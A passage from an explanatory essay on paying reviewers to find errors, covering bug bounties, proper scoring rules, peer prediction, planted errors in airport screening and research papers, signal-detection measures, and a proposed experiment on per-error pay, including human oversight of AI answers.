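Reviewers worry about whether they will be paid. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), 73% of the crowdworkers surveyed said that bonuses would make them put in more effort, but some added that this held only for clients with a good reputation. A reviewer who expects unfair rejections will report less, as they would if they expected any other adjudicator error.

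People who submit reports to Ethereum must destroy the fee, so the organisation can't profit from it. But the Ethereum Foundation has sole discretion over awards, and it still saves the bounty if it rejects a report. An outside adjudicator gives reviewers more protection. Sophos says it runs its bounty programme through another company partly because of disagreements over severity and scope.

Another option is to pay the penalty for a mistake to the reviewer who finds it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, paid 16 students to check examples for a dataset that compares AI research ideas. Each annotation earned $5. If another student found a mistake in it, $3 went from the first student to the second. This transfer didn't change the researchers' costs, so they had no financial reason to side with either student. But the second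 student had a financial reason to claim a mistake, and Wen and colleagues describe no charge for a false accusation.

In each of four rounds, new annotators checked 400 randomly chosen examples. The share they found to be mislabelled fell from 11% to 2.5%. Part of this drop may come from correcting the mistakes. If each sample came from the whole set of about 1,585 examples, corrections alone would have lowered the rate to about 4.6% by the fourth round. The rest could be because annotators became more careful or because later checkers missed more errors. Without a comparison group on flat pay, it is impossible to tell how much the $3 mattered.

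### Severity, duplicates and proof

When pay depends on severity, clear definitions leave reviewers less room to argue about how severe an error is. The Ethereum Foundation pays up to $2,000 for a low-severity fault, $10,000 for medium, $50,000 for high and $1 million for critical. It bases these levels on measurable effects, such as whether an attacker could bring down more than 0.01%, 5% or 33% of the network with a single transaction.

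Large differences in reward between levels still encourage exaggeration. Suppose a reporter can claim "medium" and get $10,000 for certain, or claim "high" and get $50,000 if the adjudicator agrees and nothing otherwise. Claiming "high" has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is above 20%. To raise that threshold to 50%, the payer would have to fine the reporter $30,000 for overclaiming, as well as withholding the $10,000.

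Some programmes pay nothing for minor faults. Sherlock's *How to Score Issue Points in a Contest* gives points only for issues of medium or high severity, and Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) shifts rewards for Firefox faults towards the highest-impact work. But reviewers then have more to gain from presenting a minor fault as a medium one.

Most programmes pay only the first person to report an error. Sherlock's *Criteria for Bug Bounty reports validity* also treats faults with the same root cause as duplicates, even in different places, so a reviewer can't collect several bounties for one repeated mistake. But paying only the first reporter encourages people to report before checking. Suppose a reviewer is 60% sure of an error, and checking would settle the matter but give a rival a 30% chance of reporting it first. With a $50 bounty, reporting at once earns $30 on average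 and checking first earns $21. If wrong reports also incur a $50 charge, reporting at once earns only $10 on average, while checking first still earns $21. Bugcrowd penalises people who use automated tools to claim common types of fault as soon as a programme opens, before showing that the faults do any harm.

Payers can also use "duplicate" as an excuse not to pay, because reporters can't see what others have sent in. Immunefi runs bounties for blockchain projects, and under its rule for one of them, Firedancer, a report counts as valid unless the project shows evidence that it already knew about the fault.

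Requiring proof makes every report more work to write, but it also makes the adjudicator less likely to make mistakes. The Ethereum Foundation discards reports without a working demonstration of the fault. It doesn't accept demonstrations that test only an isolated piece of code or start from a situation that couldn't occur on the real network. These restrictions matter because language models can also produce convincing but worthless demonstrations. A commenter on Cohen's post had seen chatbots write simulations that were hard to follow and refute.

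In other work, a reviewer could supply a corrected figure or a calculation that contradicts the paper. Beck and colleagues found that when people do this, they make fewer false corrections but also miss more errors. For serious errors that are hard to demonstrate, the payer may do better to pay part of the bounty for an incomplete report and the rest once someone confirms the error.

### Paying for probabilities

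A bounty forces reviewers to turn their doubts into a yes or no. A proper scoring rule instead pays them according to the probability they state, in such a way that they earn the most on average by stating what they really believe. Suppose a reviewer reads a passage and states a probability r that it is wrong. Let x be 1 if it turns out to be wrong and 0 if it is sound, and let p₀ be the share of such passages that are usually wrong. The reviewer earns

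$$K\left[(p_0-x)^2-(r-x)^2\right]$$

K sets the size of the payments. The reviewer gains money if r is closer to the truth than the base rate p₀, and loses money if r is further away.

If the reviewer really believes that the probability is q, the average squared error of any stated number r is (r − q)² + q(1 − q). The same is true of p₀, and q(1 − q) cancels, so the expected pay is

$$K\left[(q-p_0)^2-(r-q)^2\right]$$

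The reviewer's stated number does not affect the first term. The second term penalizes any difference between that number and the reviewer's real belief, so honest reporting is best, and an honest reviewer expects K(q − p₀)².

The table uses K = $100 and a base rate of 10%, for a reviewer who believes a passage is 60% likely to be wrong.

| Stated probability | Pay if the passage is wrong | Pay if it is sound | Average pay |
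|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 30% | $32 | −$8 | $16 |
| 60% | $65 | −$35 | $25 |
| 90% | $80 | −$80 | $16 |
| 100% | $81 | −$99 | $9 |

This rule rewards sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong passages from sound ones, rather than readiness to report. A reviewer without that ability earns nothing by calling more passages wrong, whereas one who always knows which are wrong earns $9 per passage on average. A reviewer who thinks there is a 20% chance of a grave error can also say so without risking a large loss, and the payer can then decide whether to investigate.

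The organiser must choose the passages. Otherwise a reviewer could pick hundreds of sentences that are obviously right, state a probability of zero for each and earn $1 every time. The base rate must also match the share of the chosen passages that are wrong. If only 2% are wrong and the organiser sets the base rate at 10%, a reviewer who knows this can state 2% for every passage without reading any of them and earn an average of 64 cents per passage.

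Someone must check some of the passages for errors, but not all of them. Lehmann (2024) explains in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that reviewers still do best by answering honestly when there is only a chance that the payer will check an answer. The payer could check one passage in ten and use a K of $1,000 instead of $100. But the choice of which passages to check must not depend on the reviewer's answers. If the payer checked and paid for only those passages rated at 50% or more, a reviewer who believed 35% would earn $4 on average by saying 50%, and nothing by saying 35%.

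The proof that honest reporting earns reviewers the most assumes that they care only about average pay. Those who dislike risk will state probabilities closer to the base rate, where they can't lose much. A fixed fee can cover most losses, but the payment calculation is still harder to explain than a bounty. The method also needs passages that can be judged right or wrong on their own, so it doesn't cover omissions such as a missing experiment or security check.

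Lehmann describes encouraging results from forecasting, where outcomes eventually show who was right. In a study of unlikely events, squared-error scoring improved accuracy about as much as a method that scored people against the combined judgment of others. These results don't show whether such rules also make reviewers find more errors in documents, because a forecaster doesn't have to search for the event.

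### When nobody can establish the right answer

When a payer can't look up the answer to a question, such as whether a flaw in an argument is serious, they can compare reviewers' answers with each other. The simplest scheme pays two reviewers if they agree, but this discourages people from reporting anything that others are likely to miss. In Lehmann's example, a person recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but labels it "lynx" because the other person labelling it probably won't know the species.

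The same problem arises when errors are rare. Suppose 10% of passages are wrong, and each reviewer independently thinks they see an error in 60% of the wrong passages and 10% of the sound ones. A reviewer who thinks they have found an error should expect a 30% chance that another reviewer will flag the same passage, so a reviewer paid for agreement does better by not flagging it.

Peer prediction, which Miller and others proposed in 2005, corrects this by treating each report as a forecast of what another reviewer will say. In the example, "wrong" counts as a forecast that the other reviewer has a 30% chance of flagging the passage, and "sound" as a forecast of 12%. The payer scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer who has noticed an error does best by saying "wrong", because 30% is the correct forecast.

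This calculation requires the payer to know how often passages are wrong and how reviewers form their opinions. The Bayesian truth serum doesn't require that knowledge because it uses people's predictions of each other's answers, but its original form needs many respondents. Both methods assume that reviewers start with the same expectations, and Lehmann points out that people often don't.

A more serious weakness is that honest reporting pays a reviewer best only if the other reviewers are honest too. Under the scoring rule above, with K = $100 and the average flag rate of 15% as the baseline, two honest reviewers earn about 40 cents each per passage. If both flag every passage as wrong without reading it, they earn about $23 each per passage.

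*Carrot and Stick* (2024) discusses a remedy that rewards agreement on the same item and subtracts agreement across different items. Reviewers who always say "wrong" then earn nothing, because they agree as often on different passages as on the same one. The example pays $100 for each agreement, and honest reviewers would earn $4.50 on average.

But reviewers can still agree on something irrelevant. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that anyone can see an essay's length, formatting and grammar at a glance. If 15% of passages contain a spelling mistake and both reviewers flag exactly those, they each earn $25.50 per passage under the same remedy, more than five times what honest reviewers earn. So peer prediction can reward nitpicks even more reliably than a bounty does. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme of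 this general kind, based only on reviewers' reports, can guarantee that honesty pays everyone best.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores an AI model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. AI reviewers scored this way could be rewarded for a mistaken belief they share, because that belief can also help predict their answers.

### Tests of peer prediction on people

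Experiments on people have had mixed results. In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann reviews, Gao and others had crowdworkers play a simple, repeated peer-prediction game. The players quickly settled on false reports that paid better, and people on fixed pay were more truthful. But the game favoured fixed pay because coordination was easy and honesty took no effort, whereas real reviewers have to read the material before they can report honestly.

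In 2013, Weaver and Prelec ran an experiment that resembles a per-error bounty. They asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. When people earned a small reward for each name they claimed to recognise, they claimed more of the invented names. When the researchers added the Bayesian truth serum and told people that truthful answers would earn the most, this effect almost disappeared.

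The promise itself may have caused much of the effect. Lehmann uses the term "intimidation method" for telling people that honesty pays best without explaining how the scoring works. This has improved honesty in several experiments, but the promise can be false if other people lie, and reviewers who found that out might stop trusting the payer. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people received no such promise but saw their scores after each question, and their answers still became more accurate. Lehmann still considers the evidence too weak to recommend these methods for practical use yet.

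Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme for payers with access to a few trusted graders. A trusted grader checks a random selection of items, and the payer rewards reviewers for agreeing with the grader on those items and pays a flat amount for the rest. Reviewers then gain nothing by coordinating. Gao and colleagues prove that this scheme needs fewer trusted checks than the peer-prediction schemes they compared it with. Two of the researchers had already used it to grade students' work in a large class over three years.

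The reward must still be large enough to make careful reading worthwhile. If careful reading takes $5 worth of a reviewer's time and raises the chance of agreeing with the trusted grader by 20 percentage points, a payer who checks one item in ten must offer at least $250 for agreement on a checked item. The scheme also depends on the trusted graders catching subtle errors, because a reviewer who reports one they overlooked loses money.

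## Planting known errors to measure reviewers and keep them searching

An organiser who plants an error knows where it is, so can judge whether a reviewer caught it without anyone having to find it first. Planting errors also helps keep reviewers searching. When pay depends on natural errors, careful reviewers find errors less often in better work, so they have less reason to read carefully.

### Incentive collapse

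When an AI's answers are nearly always right, an accuracy bonus hardly rewards people for reading them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the paradox can lead organisations to prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a reviewer checking an AI's answers. The AI gives a wrong answer with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which the payer can't observe, and corrects a wrong answer with probability q(e). The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer doesn't correct it, so accuracy is 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

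In the simplest version, q(e) equals e and effort costs the reviewer e²/2, which we can take to be in dollars. Half effort then costs 12.5 cents per answer. If the payer offers R for each correct final answer, the reviewer's average gain is

$$R\,[1 - p(1-e)] - \frac{e^2}{2}$$

This is highest when e = Rp. To keep effort at one half, R must therefore be 0.5/p, which grows without limit as errors become rare. A bounty paid only when the reviewer corrects an AI error requires the same reward by the same calculation, but its average cost is very different.

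| AI answers that are wrong | Reward needed for half effort | Average cost per answer, paying for every correct answer | Average cost per answer, paying only for corrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $0.25 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $0.25 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $0.25 |

Paying for correct answers is expensive because most of the money goes to answers the AI already got right. Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate rules based on accuracy have the same problem. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, the average payment must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p. Their proof assumes that a single rule must sustain effort at every error rate. A payer who knows that 1% of 10,000 answers are wrong could do better by paying only reviewers who leave fewer than 75 errors, since an idle reviewer would leave about 100 and one working at half effort about 50.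 But to apply this rule, the payer would have to do the reviewer's job of finding the remaining errors.

The proof doesn't cover bounties, because they depend on whether the AI's original answer was wrong as well as on whether the final answer is right. A bounty's average cost stays at 25 cents per answer, but the payments become rare and large. When one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer making half effort collects $500 about once in 2,000 answers. A wrong report with a 1% chance of acceptance is then worth $5 on average, forty times the cost of examining an answer at half effort.

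### Paying for sentinels

Yin and colleagues' solution is to make the AI's answer wrong on purpose in a random share ρ of the tasks, called sentinels, and pay the reviewer a bonus b for each one they correct. In the simple version, the reviewer's best choice of effort is e = ρb, which doesn't depend on p. If 5% of the answers are sentinels and the bonus is $10, reviewers make half effort however good the AI is. The bonuses cost an average of 25 cents per answer, like the bounty, but a reviewer earns one about every 40 answers. The payer also has to make the sentinels.

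Labelling companies commonly mix in "gold" items, whose answers they already know, to screen workers and set bonuses. If these items are a random sample of ordinary tasks, they don't have the same effect as planted errors, because a reviewer who approves everything still gets nearly all of them right. Gold items reward checking only if enough of them show the reviewer a wrong answer.

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only on simulated reviewers who respond to pay roughly as the model assumes. These reviewers labelled data from a survey after the 2020 US election and from a study of proteins. For equally precise statistical estimates, the scheme cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. Part of the saving may come from the setup of the comparison, because the alternatives paid for a fixed effort of 0.8 while the new scheme could use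 the cheapest level. The new scheme still did better when the reviewers made only 25–75% of the predicted effort.

The model also leaves out false alarms, since its reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. Real reviewers do, and a bonus for finding sentinels, with no penalty for wrong reports, gives them the same incentive to over-report as any other per-error bounty.

### Estimating d′ and c

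Planted errors let an organiser measure the hit rate. To measure the false alarm rate, the organiser also needs passages known to be sound that match the faulty ones in subject, length and difficulty. The closest match is the same passage without the error. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues used this method in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) to test AI reviewers on 30 scientific papers. They made four copies of each paper, left one unaltered and put about four errors in each of the others. Because the papers could already contain errors of their own, they had AI judges and automatic checks examine complaints about the unaltered copies before counting any as false alarms.

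Suppose reviewers read 200 passages, of which 40 contain a planted error and 160 are sound. The table shows a result under flat pay and two possible results under a bounty.

| Pay | Errors reported (of 40) | Sound passages reported (of 160) | d′ | Standard error of d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 16 | 8 | 1.39 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Bounty, first possible result | 28 | 40 | 1.20 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
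| Bounty, second possible result | 28 | 8 | 2.17 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

Both bounties turn up 12 more errors, but sensitivity (d′) rises only in the second result.

The standard error shows how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. With N_e planted errors and N_s sound passages, it is approximately

$$SE(d') = \sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{N_e\,\phi(z(H))^2} + \frac{F(1-F)}{N_s\,\phi(z(F))^2}}$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. For flat pay, the two terms are 0.040 and 0.028, and the square root of their sum is 0.26. The standard error of c is half as large.

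With 200 passages per pay scheme, even the large gain in sensitivity in the second result is barely significant (0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 1.51). The shift in c in the first result is five times its standard error, so a looser criterion is easy to detect. If a bounty both loosens the criterion and moderately improves sensitivity, a small study will therefore probably detect the looser criterion but miss the gain in sensitivity.

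A test needs about 170 planted errors and 680 sound passages per pay scheme to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.5 in d′. For a gain of 0.3, it needs about 475 planted errors and 1,900 sound passages. These figures apply only if all reviewers are equally able, so a real test needs more.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides real data of this kind. Twelve experts paid a flat fee checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had altered some of the ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered ratings and 10% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of 1.13 and a c of 0.72. Planted errors also need checking, because some may be invalid. The researchers discarded eight of their 34 altered ratings, for instance because the experts had no clear consensus on the right rating.

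### Unequal variances

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the bell curves for faulty and sound passages are equally wide. Planted errors usually vary in difficulty. Dong and colleagues' experts, for example, caught 29% of the two-point alterations and 55% of the four-point ones. This variation widens the curve for faulty passages, and d′ can then change even if reviewers have only become more willing to report errors.

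This happened in an experiment by Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. They asked 31 airport screeners to inspect some bags as usual, and to pass others only if they recognised every object as harmless. Among the 21 screeners who followed the stricter instruction, hits on familiar weapons rose from 79% to 90%, false alarms rose from 9% to 25%, and d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01. Eye tracking gave no sign that they had searched differently. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a measure that allows for unequal widths:

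$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\left[z(H) - s\,z(F)\right]$$

Here s is the width of the sound curve divided by the width of the faulty curve. With s set to 0.6, as in earlier baggage studies, d_a hardly changed (2.03 and 2.08).

The choice of s can reverse a conclusion about pay. In the worked example, the first bounty result has a lower d′ than flat pay (1.20 against 1.39), but if s is 0.6, it has a higher d_a (1.13 against 0.89). If s is 0.8, the two results lie on the same ROC curve. Neither difference is statistically significant, but a larger, more precise study could still get the direction wrong if it used the wrong s.

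Tracing the whole ROC curve from reviewers' confidence ratings is safer. The organiser can then compare how many errors each group catches at the same false alarm rate, without assuming a value for s. When Sterchi and colleagues used this method with another 122 screeners, s averaged 0.54, but they warn against assuming that value for other tasks.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have the most experience with planting. Their X-ray machines add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of 1–4% of passengers' bags, and a screener who presses the alarm button learns at once whether the threat was planted. European rules require extra training for screeners who miss too many, and some airports tie rewards or penalties to the results.

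Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, took an average of 125 projected threats per screener. Reaching 0.9, which researchers ideally want before a score has consequences for someone, took 481. In the last half-year, most screeners were catching over 90% of the threats, and their scores had become too similar to tell apart. Reaching 0.9 in that period would have taken 728 threats per screener, more than any of them saw. At these rates, differences in bonuses based on 20 planted errors would mostly reflect luck.

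The system recorded hits and misses but gave no usable count of false alarms. It counted only the total number of rejected bags, which included many that screeners rejected for good reasons, such as too much liquid. An airport that rewards a high hit rate is therefore close to paying for each error found with no penalty for false alarms, and it can't tell whether its top scorers are better at spotting threats or just flag more bags. Some systems can measure false alarms because they insert images of whole bags, including harmless ones.

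### Software and research papers

Software engineers have planted bugs since the 1970s to estimate how many real ones remain. The estimate depends on how well the planted bugs match the real ones. Suppose testers find 28 of 40 planted bugs, or 70%, and 14 real ones. If real bugs are just as likely to be found, the program had about 20 of them, and about six remain. If they are only half as likely to be found, it had about 40, and about 26 remain.

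Medical researchers have planted errors in manuscripts to study and teach peer review. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes five articles with ten deliberate errors each. The researchers chose older articles, from 2004 to 2007, because the trainee doctors were unlikely to have read them.

In a 2004 trial at the medical journal *BMJ*, Schroter and colleagues trained reviewers and then tested them on papers with planted errors. According to ASAPbio, which promotes reform in scientific publishing, trained reviewers found more major errors than untrained ones, but the benefit had disappeared six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. They may have seen more faults, or they may have become harsher. Testing them on some sound papers too would have helped to separate these explanations.

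### Are planted errors too easy?

Planted errors are often easier to find than natural ones. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught 79% of the real items that testers tried to smuggle through and a higher share of the projected threats. But screeners who scored better on the projected threats also did better in the smuggling tests. Planted errors can therefore show which reviewers are better while overstating how much all of them catch. It is less certain that they correctly show which pay scheme is better, because a bounty might encourage people to look for easy errors without helping them find hard ones.

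An organiser can make planted errors harder to find by testing them first. AI reviewers caught nearly all of Litvak's first set, so he also deleted important information from the papers, such as how the researchers had calculated a key measure. The seven errors that every AI reviewer missed were all deletions. An organiser can also restore real mistakes that someone has since corrected. These are as hard to see as they were originally, but reviewers could look up the corrections, and the set will still lack errors that nobody has ever noticed.

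### Can reviewers learn to recognise them?

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected threats and judged that 34% looked wrongly placed or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags. A planted error in a document might similarly stand out because its style doesn't match the surrounding text.

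In Yin and colleagues' model, the effort a reviewer puts into an ordinary item depends on how likely they think it is to be a planted one. This incentive weakens if reviewers can partly tell planted items from ordinary ones, and disappears if they can do so perfectly. If a language model writes the planted errors, it can also reword sound passages without changing their meaning, so that signs of editing don't give the errors away. The organiser should also replace the errors regularly, because scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied may have risen partly because screeners had come to know the images.

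Immediate feedback is also risky. A screener who learns that a suspicious bag contains no projected threat may wrongly conclude that it is safe. Reviewers might similarly drop a real error after learning that it wasn't planted, so it is better to wait until the end of a batch to tell them which errors were planted.

### Does planting change the criterion?

Planting makes errors more common, and people report errors more readily when they are common. This can be useful in ordinary work. Airports use planting partly for this reason, and bursts of frequent targets helped searchers in the laboratory. But c and precision measured in a test with planted errors don't carry over to normal conditions. If 20% of the passages are wrong in a test but only 2% in ordinary work, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.39 who wanted to be right as often as possible would set c about 1.8 higher at work.

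Even if reviewers kept the same hit and false alarm rates, precision in the worked example would fall at the natural error rate, from 67% to 14% with flat pay and from 41% to 5% in the first bounty result. Planting errors at the natural rate would avoid this drop, but reviewers would have to read 2,000 passages to meet 40 planted errors. Planting equally often under each pay scheme is enough to compare the schemes, provided the organiser doesn't treat precision in the test as a forecast of precision in real work.

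### An experiment on per-error pay

An experiment to settle what per-error pay does would recruit people qualified to review the material, such as programmers for code, and only then assign them at random to one of four pay schemes:

| Group | Pay | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | Fixed fee | Report errors |
| Flat pay, low threshold | Fixed fee | Report anything at least 20% likely to be an error |
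| Bounty | Smaller fee plus $3 per accepted error | Report errors |
| Bounty with a charge | Smaller fee plus $3 per accepted error, minus $0.75 per wrong report | Report errors |

The charge makes 20% the most profitable threshold, the same as in the second group's instruction. If that group catches as many errors as the bounty groups with no more false alarms, the payer can get the same benefit by changing a sentence in the instructions. A pilot would set the fees so that all groups earn about the same on average, say $90. Otherwise, a difference between groups could come from the amount of pay rather than how people earn it.

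Each reviewer would read 20 short documents of ten passages each, with no time limit. Five documents would have no planted errors, and the other 15 would contain 40 in total. Half of the planted errors would be real mistakes restored from earlier versions and half would be invented, to show whether pay affects detection of both kinds equally. Different reviewers would see planted errors in different passages, so that most passages could be compared with and without an error.

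Reviewers would rate how likely each passage is to contain a serious error and write a short report on each fault they claim. Adjudicators who don't know the reviewer's group would sort the reports into planted errors, other serious errors, nitpicks and wrong reports. The bounty would pay the same for nitpicks as for serious errors, to test whether this leads reviewers to report more of them. The main measure would be the ROC curve from the ratings, along with d′ and c from the reports, nitpicks per document, and time spent on the five documents without planted errors.

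The number of reviewers needed depends on how much they differ in ability. If their true d′ values have a standard deviation of 0.5, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 between two groups requires 56 reviewers in each. Comparing each of three groups with a fourth that gets flat pay requires a stricter test to allow for the extra comparisons, which raises the number to about 75 per group, or 300 in all. Paying them would cost about $27,000, and writing the errors and judging the reports would cost extra.

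A higher ROC curve in the bounty group would show a real gain in sensitivity. But if the curve were higher only for invented errors, not restored ones, reviewers would probably have learned to recognize signs of planting.

A second stage could test whether bounties attract better reviewers by advertising flat pay to half of a new pool and a bounty to the other half. Everyone who signed up would then get whichever scheme paid more for their own results. Both groups would work on the same terms, so any difference in d′ would come from who had applied.
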